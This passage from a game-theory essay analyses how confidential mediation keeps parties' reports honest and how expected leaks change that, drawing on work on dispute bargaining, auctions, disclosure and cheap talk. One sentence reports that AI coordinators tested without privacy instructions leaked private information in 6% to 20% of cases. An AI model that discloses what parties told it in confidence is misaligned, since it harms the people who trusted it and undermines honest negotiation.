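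With these payoffs, obfuscation helps only if the probability that a party is strong lies between 40% and about 57%. Above that range, everyone accepts an equal split without any talks. Below it, a strong party refuses an equal split because it thinks its opponent is too likely to be weak. For example, when the probability is one in three, the mediator's best rule is to propose a 0.7 to 0.3 split in three-quarters of mixed matches. It makes no proposal in the other mixed matches or when both parties report strength. This rule keeps the peace 77.8% of the time, and open talk with a public lottery does just as well. Hörner and colleagues found that mediation also has an advantage whenever fighting is very destructive.

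The rule is also fragile, because a strong party is indifferent between accepting half and fighting. If one weak party in ten claims to be strong, the chance that a strong party offered an equal split faces a weak opponent rises from 42.9% to 43.7%, and fighting becomes worth slightly more than half. As Casella and colleagues point out, even the smallest departure from complete honesty must lead some strong parties to refuse, so the chance of peace drops suddenly.

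The parties may also not need a mediator to obfuscate. Hörner and colleagues compared mediation mainly with a single exchange of messages, and they acknowledge that longer conversations might do better. Forges and Vida (2013), in *Implementation of communication equilibria by correlated cheap talk*, proved that two parties can reproduce essentially any communication equilibrium by talking directly, possibly for a very long time, if they first receive correlated private signals. Someone still has to provide those signals, but the parties don't have to tell that provider anything confidential.

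### Secrets that don't change the value of fighting

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*, reached the opposite conclusion for disputes in which each side's secret is its own cost of fighting. They proved that mediation in these disputes has the same set of possible outcomes as direct talk, regardless of the mediator's biases or how many private meetings it holds.

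In one example, a country makes another a final offer over a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost the first country 0.1 and the second either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. The first country could offer 0.4, keep 0.6 and be sure of peace. It does better to demand everything, which a high-cost opponent accepts and a low-cost one rejects, because this brings ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7 on average. They therefore go to war half the time. If a mediator passed on what the second country told it, a high-cost country would claim that its costs were low, in order to get 0.4 instead of nothing. If the mediator passed on nothing, the second country could safely be honest, but the first would still demand everything.

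To prove the general result, Fey and Ramsay replaced the mediator with a lottery that the parties run themselves. Each party announces its cost and a random number between 0 and 1. The parties add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part of the sum, and use it to pick one of the settlements that the mediator might have proposed. Neither party can rig the draw, because the result is random as long as one of the numbers is. If either party departs from the chosen settlement, both refuse to settle.

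This works because a country's payoff from war doesn't depend on its opponent's costs, so a settlement it would have accepted from a discreet mediator is still better than war after the opponent has announced those costs. In the dispute over strength, by contrast, a strong party that learns its opponent is weak expects a payoff of 0.7 from fighting, up from 0.5. Both teams of researchers attribute their different results to this difference.

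The most a buyer would pay is like a cost of fighting, because it doesn't affect what the goods are worth to the seller. Fey and Ramsay mention a similar result for buyers and sellers who submit sealed bids. The proof relies on both sides walking away if either asks for more, so it doesn't show that secrecy has no value in a sale. A seller who learns that the buyer would pay 100 doesn't demand 99, because it expects the buyer to leave. But a buyer who would rather gain 1 than nothing might well stay, and then the leak hurts the buyer. The theorem shows that an equilibrium without this harm exists, but not that bargainers would reach it.

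Fey and Ramsay also examined records of 688 international crises. Mediators who only gathered and passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other kinds of mediation helped. They cite a study by Burcu Savun in which the predicted chance of success was 1.4% for mediators with no independent information about the parties and 39.7% for those with a lot. But Savun measured information by diplomatic, trade and military ties, which also give a mediator leverage. Mediators may also be drawn to particular kinds of crisis, so these figures don't isolate the value of what the parties confide.

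The theorem also assumes that the parties know their own positions from the start. Gottardi and Mezzetti drop this assumption. In their model, the mediator's private meetings help each party gradually discover what a settlement is worth to it. They show that this always allows an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation can't guarantee.

### The price of relying on unverified reports

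A secret can matter to the other side even if nobody is threatening to fight. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, consider a seller who knows which buyers a product suits. For example, the product might be a mainstream version that suits two of three buyers, or a niche version that suits only the third. The buyers think there is a 20% chance that it is the niche version, and each buys if they see at least a one in three chance that the product suits them. The seller wants as many sales as possible. If it talks to the buyers directly, it can expect at most two sales, because it would make whichever claim sold more.

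A platform that can't check the product can still help by committing to a rule for randomizing its announcements. If the seller reports the niche version, the platform announces "niche" with probability 1/3 and "could be either" otherwise. If the seller reports the mainstream version, the platform announces "mainstream" with probability 2/3 and "could be either" otherwise. After "could be either", the chance of the niche version is exactly one in three, and all three buyers buy. "Niche" brings one sale, and "mainstream" brings two. Either report therefore averages 2.33 sales, so the seller has no reason to lie.

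To keep the seller honest, the platform must sometimes make an announcement that hurts the seller. If it could verify the product, it would never have to announce "niche" and could raise the average to 2.6. Corrao and Dai proved that this kind of loss always occurs when there is a single informed party, its preferences don't depend on the facts it knows, and verified information would do better than direct talk. A mediator that relies on unverified reports can then achieve only part of that improvement, and sometimes none.

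### Information as the reward for honesty

A mediator can also reward honest reports with information. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible*, study parties that still act independently, such as competing firms that each set their own price after receiving private advice. One of the services that prompted their question was RealPage's software, which used non-public data from competing landlords to recommend rents. Dai and Merotto assume that each firm's best price rises linearly with its rivals' prices and that the firms' types are independent.

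In this model, a firm's report can affect its profit in two ways. It may change the prices that the mediator recommends to rivals, and it may change how much the firm learns about those prices before setting its own. Let A(r) be the total of rivals' prices that a firm expects after reporting r, and V(t, A) the value to a firm of type t of responding to that total as well as it can. Let σ²(r) be the variance of the recommendations that the firm receives after reporting r. Recommendations that never vary tell a firm nothing, while ones that vary with rivals' prices help it respond to them. A firm of type t reports truthfully if

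½σ²(t) − ½σ²(r) ≥ V(t, A(r)) − V(t, A(t)) for every false report r.

The left side is the information the firm would give up by lying, and the right side is what it would gain by changing its rivals' behaviour. The formula covers double deviations because it allows the firm to choose its best price after a lie.

Dai and Merotto proved that when the firms' secrets are their production costs, even a perfectly discreet mediator learns nothing useful, whatever the distribution of costs. A high-cost firm wants to charge more than a low-cost one, and any firm wants to charge more when its rivals do. Recommendations that firms are willing to follow must therefore tend to pair high-cost firms with high rival prices. But high-cost firms benefit less from those prices, because they earn less on each extra sale. To keep the firms honest, the mediator would have to pair high rival prices with low-cost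 reports. It can satisfy both requirements only if rivals' expected prices don't depend on the report, and the firms then charge what they would have charged without a mediator.

The result changes if the firms' secrets are about demand for their products. A firm with high demand wants to charge more and also benefits more when its rivals charge more, so the two requirements no longer conflict. But every firm would still like its rivals to charge more, and a low-demand firm needs compensation for admitting that its demand is low.

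The mediator can give a firm with low demand a reason to report it truthfully by sometimes giving it useful information in return. The mediator asks each firm only whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. If every firm reports low demand, the mediator sometimes announces this. In all other cases, it sends the same neutral message. A firm that reports high demand always gets the neutral message and learns nothing from it, but its rivals charge more on average. A firm that reports low demand faces lower rival prices but sometimes learns that every firm's demand is low, which helps it set its own price.

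This is enough compensation only if the lowest possible demand is far below the average. With two firms, no production costs, and a rival's price that affects a firm's sales half as strongly as its own price, the lowest demand must be less than a fifth of the average. Otherwise, no rule can get useful information from the firms. When useful communication is possible, it leaves no type of firm worse off.

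A mediator can provide this reward because it can make what a firm learns depend on what that firm reported. In this model, that is the only advantage of using a mediator. Public announcements can't provide the reward, because when all the firms declare their demand at the same time, each hears the same declarations from its rivals whatever it says itself. Every firm then makes the claim that leads its rivals to charge the most.

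Firms in the model keep making their own decisions and never sign a deal, so it doesn't transfer directly to a mediator that proposes a single settlement. But it does show that secrecy alone may not produce useful reports. Dai and Merotto also found cases in which firms would benefit from agreeing to share their data if they did so before seeing it, but wouldn't report it honestly afterwards. One example is data on product quality, when higher quality raises both demand and production costs, but mainly costs. In such cases, a mediator would do better to get access to the firms' records in advance than to ask the firms once they know what the data shows.

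## What does an expected leak do to the truth-telling condition?

The rule that kept the peace 87.5% of the time in the dispute game works because a strong party offered half the prize can't tell whether its opponent is weak. A leak can remove that uncertainty. Neither Hörner and colleagues nor Casella and colleagues modeled leaks, so the calculations below extend their game and are not their results.

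As before, a fight is worth 0.7 to a strong party facing a weak one, nothing to the weak one, and 0.35 to each of two equals. Suppose that, with probability λ, each party learns the other's report after seeing the mediator's proposal but before deciding whether to accept it. λ covers only leaks that add to what the proposal already reveals. Both parties know λ, and it is the same whatever they report, so neither can infer anything from the absence of a leak.

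### A leak under the old rule

Suppose the mediator keeps using the rule that was best without leaks. In a match between a strong and a weak party, that rule proposes an equal split with probability 3/8 and a 0.7 to 0.3 split otherwise.

A strong party that is offered half and learns that its opponent reported weakness will refuse, because it can get 0.7 by fighting. The weak party then gets nothing. An honest weak party therefore receives half from a strong opponent only if its report doesn't leak, and its overall expectation is

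½ × 0.5 + ½ × (⅝ × 0.3 + ⅜ × (1 − λ) × 0.5) = 0.4375 − 0.09375λ.

A weak party that claims to be strong still expects 0.4375, whatever λ is, because only its false claim can leak, and that gives a strong opponent more reason to accept half. Without a leak, the weak party expects the same from honesty as from lying, so any leak makes lying the better choice. Strong parties still have no reason to claim weakness, and the leak raises what an honest strong party expects from 0.525 to 0.525 + 0.0375λ.

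Hörner and colleagues proved that the weak party's truth-telling condition always holds with equality under the best rule, which is why the old rule left weak parties exactly indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If a weak party did strictly better by telling the truth, the mediator could settle more disputes between strong parties and still get truthful reports. A mediator that maximises the chance of peace therefore leaves no margin to absorb a leak.

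With λ at 0.1, though, lying gains a weak party only 0.009, less than 1% of the prize. A weak party that dislikes lying, or hasn't calculated the gain, might well stay honest. If every weak party were honest, and strong parties accepted half unless they learned that the opponent was weak, the chance of peace would fall only from 87.5% to 85.6%.

But strong parties were also indifferent about accepting half, so they will refuse it if they expect even a few weak parties to lie. A gain from lying of less than 1% of the prize can therefore lead to many more fights.

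The result need not be lying. Casella and colleagues found a second equilibrium under the same rule, in which everyone reports honestly but strong parties refuse every equal split. It survives small leaks almost unchanged, except that a strong party accepts half if it learns that its opponent is also strong. An honest weak party now expects

½ × 0.5 + ½ × ⅝ × 0.3 = 0.344,

and one that claims strength expects 0.3125 + 0.125λ, so honesty pays as long as λ is below one in four. With a very small leak, this equilibrium keeps the peace only about 56% of the time. A leak thus destroys the equilibrium in which parties are both honest and obedient, but the theory doesn't determine which of the two they give up.

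### What it costs to keep reports honest

A mediator that knows λ can change its rule to restore the incentive to report honestly. Let b be the chance that it proposes an equal split, rather than the 0.7 to 0.3 split, after one strong and one weak report. Let p be the chance that it proposes an equal split to two strong parties. Under the old rule, b was 3/8 and p was 1/2.

A weak party reports honestly if

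½ × 0.5 + ½ × [(1 − b) × 0.3 + b × (1 − λ) × 0.5] ≥ ½ × [(1 − b) × 0.7 + b × 0.5] + ½ × p × 0.5,

which simplifies to

p ≤ 0.2 + (0.8 − λ)b.

The mediator can therefore settle more disputes between strong parties if it proposes more equal splits in mixed matches. As before, these splits make honesty more attractive to weak parties and lying less attractive. With a leak, the splits do less to reward honesty, because a strong party that learns its opponent is weak won't accept half.

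A strong party that has learned nothing must also be willing to accept half. Compared with fighting, accepting costs it 0.2 against a weak opponent and gains it 0.15 against a strong one. It accepts if 0.15p ≥ 0.2b, or p ≥ 4b/3. Both conditions can hold only if

b ≤ 0.15 / (0.40 + 0.75λ).

Two weak parties always settle. Parties in a mixed match settle unless the mediator proposes half and the weak report leaks, which happens with probability λb. Two strong parties settle with probability p. With p as high as honesty allows, the chance of peace is

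¼ + ½ × (1 − λb) + ¼ × [0.2 + (0.8 − λ)b] = 0.80 + (0.20 − 0.75λ)b.

If λ is below 0.20/0.75, or 4/15, peace becomes more likely as b rises, so the mediator sets b as high as it can. If λ is above 4/15, each equal split in a mixed match causes more fights through leaks than it prevents between strong parties, so the mediator does best to set b to zero.

| Leak probability λ | Equal split proposed in a mixed match (b) | No proposal to two strong parties (1 − p) | Chance of peace | Weak party's expected payoff | Strong party's expected payoff |
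|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 0.438 | 0.525 |
| 0.1 | 31.6% | 57.9% | 83.9% | 0.424 | 0.528 |
| 0.2 | 27.3% | 63.6% | 81.4% | 0.414 | 0.530 |
| Above 4/15 | 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.400 | 0.540 |

When b is zero, every proposal reveals both reports, so a leak reveals nothing more, and the chance of peace is 80%, the same as under open talk with a public lottery. If the chance of a leak is above about one in four, a confidential mediator has no advantage over open talk in this game.

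About half of the 3.6 points of peace lost at a λ of 0.1 would be lost even if everybody stayed honest under the old rule, because some strong parties would learn that they could win. The mediator gives up the rest to keep weak parties honest, mostly by leaving more pairs of strong parties without a proposal.

As the leak grows, the expected payoff of weak parties falls from 0.438 to 0.400, while strong parties gain slightly. If parties already know their strength when they choose a mediator, only weak ones have reason to insist on secrecy, so a party that insists may reveal that it is weak.

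A mediator that expects leaks can therefore either keep the old rule and risk hearing lies, or accept more failed talks in exchange for honest reports. The AI coordinators that Wang and Jiang tested without privacy instructions leaked in 6% to 20% of cases, though they did not have to propose deals. If λ were in that range, the best honest rule would keep the peace 85% of the time at the low end and 81% at the high end.

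Setting b to zero also makes strong parties less likely to refuse half when they expect lies, which may matter more than the leak. For any b above zero, the best rule leaves strong parties indifferent about accepting half, so they refuse if they expect even a few lies. With b at zero, a strong party is offered half only if its opponent also claimed strength. By the formula that Casella and colleagues derived, the strong party would then accept even if as many as three in four weak parties were lying. If the mediator's secrecy or the parties' honesty is in doubt, it might be reasonable to give up the extra 7.5 points for this robustness.

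### How far the threshold depends on the numbers

The figure of 4/15 belongs to this example. If θ is the part of the prize that survives a fight and q is the chance that a party is strong, the same steps give a threshold of

λ* = (2θ − 1) / (2 − q).

This holds where obfuscation helps and a fight destroys less than a third of the prize. With θ at 0.7, the threshold moves only from 25% to 28% across the range of q where obfuscation helps. The threshold is more sensitive to how much of the prize a fight destroys. If four-fifths of the prize survives a fight and two-thirds of parties are strong, secrecy remains useful until the leak probability reaches 45%.

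Outside the range where obfuscation helps, the leak may do no harm. When one party in three is strong and θ is 0.7, the proposals made under the mediator's best rule already reveal each report, so the chance of peace is 77.8% at any λ.

The best rule in the table is the best only among rules under which every party reports truthfully. Without leaks, the revelation principle implies that no other rule could do better. When leaks are expected, a rule under which some parties lie could in principle do better, because a party that shades its report exposes less than one that tells the mediator the truth.

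Letting parties sometimes lie doesn't seem to help when λ is 1, so that every report leaks and mediation becomes open talk. Hörner and colleagues proved that no equilibrium of open talk in which parties sometimes lie can match the 87.5% chance of peace under a discreet mediator. Lying can also lower the chance of peace below 80%. Suppose one weak party in five claims strength, and the mediator still proposes a 0.7 to 0.3 split when one party claims strength and the other admits weakness, and equal splits otherwise. To keep weak parties willing to admit weakness, the mediator must make no proposal to about 75% of pairs in which both claim strength, and the chance of peace falls to about 73%. Whether lying helps when leaks are possible but not certain is an open question.

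### When the mediator misjudges λ

A mediator rarely knows its leak probability, λ, exactly, and honesty depends on the λ that the parties expect. Overestimating it does less harm than underestimating it. If the mediator adopts the rule for a λ of 0.1 and nobody expects a leak, weak parties strictly prefer honesty and the chance of peace is 85.5%, only 2 percentage points below the best possible. If the parties expect a λ of 0.2 under that rule, weak parties do better by lying and the honest equilibrium breaks down again. A cautious mediator would therefore plan for a somewhat higher λ than it expects, up to the point where revealing everything would work just as well.

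### Leaks after the deal

The calculation assumes that the leak comes while a strong party can still refuse. A leak after a binding settlement doesn't change the payoffs in this game, but it can hurt a party in later disputes.

Suppose an honest weak party would lose an amount c in later disputes if its report became known, while a false claim of strength would cost it nothing. Honesty then requires

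p ≤ 0.2 + 0.8b − 4λc,

and the best honest rule has b = 0.375 − 7.5λc and a chance of peace of 0.875 − 2.5λc, as long as λc is no more than 0.05. An expected later loss of just 1% of the prize thus reduces the chance of peace from 87.5% to 85%. Revealing everything through the proposals doesn't solve this problem if the later opponents are people who never saw those proposals.

### Leaked reports and leaked facts

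In all these cases the other side learns what a party *said*. If it learned how strong the party really was, the leak would instead make weak parties more willing to tell the truth, though it would still cause some fights. If a weak party claimed strength under the old rule, a strong opponent that discovered its weakness would refuse half, and a weak opponent that discovered it would refuse 0.3, because fighting an equal is worth 0.35. The payoff from lying would fall to 0.4375 − 0.234λ, below the payoff from honesty of 0.4375 − 0.094λ.

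When a mediator collects documents as well as statements, the effect of an expected leak depends on which of them might leak. If a party's financial accounts might leak, a false statement that contradicts them is risky. If only the statement might leak, a false one is safer than a true one.

An experiment on leaked facts suggests that people respond less neatly than this. In *Who Cares When Value (Mis)Reporting May Be Found Out?*, Di Cagno, Güth and colleagues (2023) had sellers send buyers a message about a company's value. The buyer might learn the true value before offering a price, with a probability that both sides knew. Sellers misreported the value in 85.5% of messages. Raising the leak probability from 10% to 40% hardly changed how often they told the truth, but it made the average lie smaller.

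Sellers may have had little fear of exposure because it carried little penalty. Di Cagno and colleagues found that buyers who caught a lie based their offers on the true value and did not explicitly punish the liar. The seller's message also went straight to the buyer, with no mediator. The experiment therefore doesn't test the dispute calculation, but it gives reason not to assume that people adjust their honesty closely to a known λ.

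### Rules that leave some slack

A small enough leak need not make anyone lie if the truth-telling condition has slack, meaning that players do strictly better by reporting truthfully than by lying. Dai and Merotto contrast their own model with one by Bonatti and colleagues, in which an adviser elicits private information and charges for its recommendations. In that model, the design that is best for the players leaves slack. The mediator in the dispute game can reward honesty only through the deals it proposes, so it has no slack unless it accepts more fights.

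A leak may also leave the best report unchanged, even when it hurts the person who made the report. In *Auctions with leaks about early bids*, Fischer, Guth and colleagues (2020) studied auctions in which a second bidder learns the first bidder's bid with a known probability. They found that when the winner pays their own bid, the leak mostly doesn't affect equilibrium bids.

Suppose two bidders each value an item at anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and each bids half its value when there is no leak. If the first bidder bids 30, it wins when the rival's value is below 60, which is 60% of the time. If that bid leaks, the rival outbids it whenever the rival's value is above 30, so the first bidder wins only 30% of the time. A bid of 20 wins 40% of the time without a leak and 20% with one. Because the leak halves the chance of winning at either bid, bidding lower gives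 no protection against it.

The dispute game differs because a weak party can escape the harm entirely by changing its report, as could the buyer who reported 81 instead of 100 under a fixed price of 80. Whether an expected leak causes misreporting thus depends on how likely the leak is and how much less a leaked false report would harm the party than a leaked true one.

### More than two types

With only two types, a party must either tell the truth or claim the opposite. Reports about prices can move by degrees. Take the earlier buyer who would pay 100 but shades its report to 67 under the midpoint rule. Now suppose that, if the report leaks, the seller demands almost exactly the reported figure and the buyer pays it. A report of r then brings an expected gain of

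(1 − λ) × (r − 0.0075r²) + λ × (r − 0.01r²),

which is highest at r = 200 / (3 + λ). The best report falls smoothly from 67 without a leak to 62 when λ is one in four, and to 50 when a leak is certain.

In this case, the buyer would shade its report under the midpoint rule even without a leak, so there is no threshold at which it stops being honest. The expected leak increases the shading, but at moderate values of λ it adds less than the buyer's wish for a lower price does.

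## Do parties understate, overstate or say nothing?

The buyer who lowered its report from 67 to 62 as a leak became more likely feared that a seller would use the report to raise the price. A builder may instead expect its bid to reach a trade union, an inventor may expect an idea to reach a manufacturer, and a company may expect its accounts to reach its bank. How a party distorts its report depends on who would use the leaked information and what they would do with it, and some leaks make honesty more attractive.

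### Bidders who hide their gain

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that each bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to them, because their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. A bidder who values the item at 100 but bids 90 saves nothing when the best rival bid is below 90, and misses a profitable purchase when that bid is between 90 and 100.

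Yet Vickrey auctions are rare. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, attribute this partly to fear of cheating, but especially to bidders' reasons for not bidding honestly. They modeled auctions in which third parties capture a fraction of the gain that the auction reveals. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, gives an example in which builders compete for a government contract and the lowest bidder wins. The winner bids its true cost of $100 million and is paid the amount of the next-lowest bid, $150 million. It still has to negotiate with licensing boards, banks, construction companies and unions, which all know that it has $50 million it doesn't need, so it will wish it had overstated its cost.

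A simple case shows how large the distortion is. Let n bidders compete for an item, with each bidder's value v equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The winner bids b and pays the best rival bid p. Outsiders then take a fraction f of the gap between the two, so the winner keeps

v − p − f(b − p).

Suppose every rival bids a fixed share k of its value. A bidder who bids kz, as if its value were z, wins if all the rivals' values are below z, which has probability zⁿ⁻¹. When it wins, the price averages kz(n − 1)/n and the gap averages kz/n. Its expected gain is therefore

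zⁿ⁻¹ × [v − kz(n − 1)/n − fkz/n] = vzⁿ⁻¹ − kzⁿ(n − 1 + f)/n.

This is highest when (n − 1)v = k(n − 1 + f)z. In equilibrium the bidder must find it best to bid the same share as everyone else, so z has to equal v, and

k = (n − 1)/(n − 1 + f).

When f is 0, everyone bids honestly. When f is 1 and there are two bidders, each bids half its value. They would bid the same in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, because a winner who loses the whole gap to outsiders also ends up paying its own bid. Bidders understate less when they face more competition. With six bidders and f still at 1, each bids five-sixths of its value.

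If the winning bid leaks with probability λ, and outsiders who learn it take a share s of the gap, then f is λ × s. A one in four chance of losing the whole gap leads two bidders to bid 80% of their values. Even a tiny leak causes some shading. If a bidder with a value of 100 bids 99 instead of 100, it gives up only the rare auctions in which the rival bids between 99 and 100, and it would have gained at most 1 from winning those. In every auction it still wins, the lower bid reduces the gap that outsiders can share by 1.

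The seller bears the whole cost, as the averages for two bidders show.

| Fraction outsiders take (f) | Bid as a share of value | Seller's revenue | Outsiders' take | Bidders' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1/4 | 80% | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.333 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

With n bidders, the seller receives k(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average and the outsiders receive fk/(n + 1). These add up to (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is what the seller would receive without a leak. This matches Rothkopf's summary of the 1990 result, in which bidders adjust their bids by the full amount they expect to lose to third parties, so whoever runs the auction pays for the leak. If everybody already expects the leak, bidders as a group therefore have little to gain from better secrecy, but the seller has a good reason to pay for it. An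 unexpected leak would instead hurt the winner.

The calculation is generous to bidders in one respect. It lets outsiders claim a share of the gap between the bids, but outsiders who know that everyone bids 80% of their value can work out that a bidder at 80 would have paid 100. They may then demand a share of the larger gap between 100 and the price. One might expect bidders to give up shading, since it no longer hides anything. In fact they shade more. With two bidders, the same steps now give

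k = (1 − 2f)/(1 − f),

so when f is one in four they bid 67% of their values instead of 80%. A bidder with a value of 60 who bid honestly would look like one with a value of 90, and would have to pay outsiders accordingly. When f reaches one half, the formula gives zero and there is no longer an equilibrium of this kind.

### When the listener is a rival or the auctioneer

Fischer and colleagues found that second-price auctions have several equilibria when a rival may learn the first bidder's bid before the auction ends. A rival that learns it can't profitably win is indifferent among losing bids, so it can choose one that hurts or helps the first bidder.

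Suppose that in a second-price auction the first bidder's value is 60, the rival's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the first bidder's bid has a one in four chance of leaking to the rival. If the bid leaks, a spiteful rival who can't win bids just below it, so the first bidder pays almost its full bid. The first bidder's best bid is then 60/(1 + ¼) = 48. A friendly rival who can't win bids zero after a leak, so the first bidder gets the item for nothing. Its best bid is then 60/(1 − ¼) = 80, which is above its value because a higher leaked bid makes the rival more likely to drop out. With the same chance of the same leak, a bidder understates its value if it expects spite and overstates it if it expects friendliness.

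The auctioneer can also misuse a bid. In Rothkopf's example, the two best bids are $15 and $10, and the auctioneer invents a bid of $14 to raise the price from $10 to $14. Bidders who expect this lower their bids exactly as much as they would if outsiders were taking the extra money. Here the seller gets that money, but because the bids are lower, the seller's average revenue is the same as in an honest auction.

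### Parties who overstate

The builder with costs of $100 million hides its gain, as a buyer does, but it does so by overstating its cost. If two builders each have costs anywhere from $100 million to $200 million, and f is one in four, this builder bids $120 million. Under the earlier midpoint rule, a seller with no costs overstates its cost by as much as the buyer whose ceiling is 100 understates that ceiling.

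The listener may be someone the builder won't bargain with. Rothkopf points out that a government would struggle to explain paying $50 million more than the winner asked for. The gap also shows that competition was weak, so it may lead to political pressure to control the winner's market power. Bidders who foresee that pressure may change their bids too.

Weak parties in the dispute game overstate their strength for another reason: an opponent who learns they are weak will fight. They can't exaggerate by degrees, as they could with a price, so their only useful lie is to claim full strength.

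A single party can distort different facts in opposite directions. A defendant who expects its words to reach the plaintiff has reason to overstate how strong its defence is and understate how much money it has. So a mediator can't assume that a party who exaggerates one thing exaggerates everything.

### Facts that lose their value once told

Misreporting a number doesn't help someone whose secret is an idea. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) described what economists now call the disclosure paradox. Buyers don't know what information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for free. If an inventor describes a new process to a manufacturer, the manufacturer may no longer need to pay for it.

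An inventor could describe an idea to a trusted mediator, which would judge its value to a manufacturer and propose a price. Suppose the inventor could earn 20 by using the idea alone, and the mediator would propose 50. With probability λ, the manufacturer learns the idea before paying, uses it and destroys the inventor's own market, leaving the inventor with nothing. Telling the mediator then earns the inventor (1 − λ) × 50 on average, which is more than 20 only if λ is below 60%. If the inventor could earn 45 alone, λ would have to be below 10%. A bidder shades its bid a little more with each increase in λ, but an inventor tells the mediator everything when λ is below a threshold and nothing when it is above. The threshold is lower for inventors who can earn more alone, so they are the first to stop using the mediator as λ rises.

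If an owner describes an idea too vaguely for a buyer to copy, the buyer may also be unable to price it. Arrow suggests that a buyer who can't inspect information might pay the average value of similar information in the past. That price is too low for an unusually good idea, which gives its owner another reason not to sell.

Property rights would solve the problem if they were complete. Arrow doubted that they could be, because using information tends to reveal it, employees take it with them to other firms, and it is hard to define legally where one piece of information ends and another begins. If someone discovers that a certain metal resists high heat, for example, a competitor can use the discovery without copying it by testing chemically related metals. A mediator faces a similar problem with inferential disclosure. If it proposes a high price for an idea it hasn't described, the manufacturer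 learns that the idea works and may be able to guess where to look. One proposed answer is secure hardware that lets a buyer's software evaluate an idea and then delete it.

Arrow also saw an advantage in leaks. Once an idea exists, society benefits most if everyone can use it for free, and it spreads more easily because it is hard to own. The harm comes earlier, when people who expect to lose control of their ideas invest less in producing them or keep them secret.

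### When silence gives the fact away

Silence protects Arrow's inventor, but it can expose someone whose secret is easy to check. Suppose a used machine is worth 40, 60, 80 or 100 with equal probability, and its owner has an inspection report that proves which. If silence revealed nothing, buyers would offer the average of 70, so owners of machines worth 80 or 100 would show the report. Buyers would then infer that a silent owner's machine was worth 40 or 60 and offer 50, so the owner of a machine worth 60 would show the report too. Only the owner of a machine worth 40 would have no reason to show it, and buyers would infer that value from the owner's silence. Economists call this unravelling, an argument that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) traces to Paul Milgrom's work of 1981.

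The argument fails if buyers aren't sure that the owner has a report. Suppose half of all owners never had the machine inspected, and buyers can't tell who they are. Owners with reports of 80 or 100 still show them, but those with reports of 40 or 60 can now hide among the owners who have nothing to show. The average value of a silent owner's machine is

(½ × 70 + ¼ × 50) / (½ + ¼) = 63.

An owner with a report of 60 then does better by staying silent. A mediator might remove this protection by asking whether a document exists before asking to see it, if the party can't safely lie about having it.

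Silence is also less revealing if a party doesn't know how its audience will react to the information, a case CLS Blue Sky Blog examines. High profits would reassure a bank but encourage a plaintiff to ask for more. If a company can't tell which of them might see its accounts, keeping the accounts private doesn't imply that profits are high or low.

Most price limits are hard to prove. A buyer who would pay 100 can still claim that it won't go above 70, so the seller learns little from the claim or its absence. If buyers could prove their limits, for example with a board resolution that caps the budget, unravelling would start with those who have the lowest caps. They would disclose their caps, and sellers would take silence as a sign of a bigger budget.

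Some procedures avoid the problem because the parties never have to state their limits. In an ordinary rising auction, bidding stops when the last rival drops out, so nobody learns how much more the winner would have paid. Even a losing bidder may not reveal what the item is worth to it. Rothkopf advised a bidder that valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million. It stopped bidding at $65 million, and the seller could not tell that it valued the licence more highly.

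If a mediator knows that a party has accounts and the party refuses to show them, the unravelling argument applies inside the caucus. The mediator lowers its estimate of the party's position and bases its proposed terms on that estimate. The other side can then infer from the proposal roughly what the accounts would have shown, although neither it nor the mediator has seen them.

### A second listener can make a party honest

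The expected leaks discussed so far made parties less honest or had no effect, but an expected leak can also make a party more honest if it would reach someone who rewards the opposite claim. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker who knows which of two situations is true and can make claims that carry no direct penalty and that nobody can check. Two listeners each choose an action based on what they believe. One example is a firm whose profits interest both its trade union and the agencies that rate its bonds.

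The firm wants the rating agencies to think profits are high, to get a better rating, and the union to think they are low, to keep wage demands down. Suppose the rating matters more to a profitable firm, which has more to invest, and wage demands would hurt an unprofitable firm more. The numbers below are what the firm gains or loses when listeners believe profits are high rather than low.

| True profits | From the rating agencies | From the union | From both together |
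|---|---|---|---|
| High | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Low | +2 | −4 | −2 |

In private, the firm always tells the agencies that profits are high, because it gains either 5 or 2 by doing so, so they have no reason to believe it. It always tells the union that profits are low, and the union ignores it too. If both hear the same statement, a firm with high profits gains 2 by saying so, while a firm with low profits would lose 2 by claiming high profits. The firm is therefore honest in public and both listeners can believe it, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

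A private statement that may leak is an intermediate case between private and public talk. Suppose the firm speaks to the agencies in private and the union learns what it said with probability λ. A firm with high profits gains at least 5 − 3 = 2 from telling the truth, whatever λ is. A firm with low profits gains 2 − 4λ from claiming high profits, so it tells the truth if λ is at least one half and lies if a leak is less likely than that. This result requires the union's stake to be large enough and the firm's gains and losses to differ between good times and bad. If a better rating were worth 5 and wage demands cost 3 in both situations, the firm would announce high profits whether or not it had them, and nobody would learn anything from a public statement.

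A mediator should ask who would hear a leak, because that affects whether the leak would deter lying. A company that tells a mediator it is almost bankrupt may get a lower settlement figure. If the plaintiff might hear this, the company has even more reason to say it, because the plaintiff may lower its demands too. But if the company's bank might hear it, a healthy company risks its credit. In most two-party disputes, the most likely listener is the opponent, who usually responds to the lie in a way that also benefits the liar, so expecting a leak seldom deters lying.

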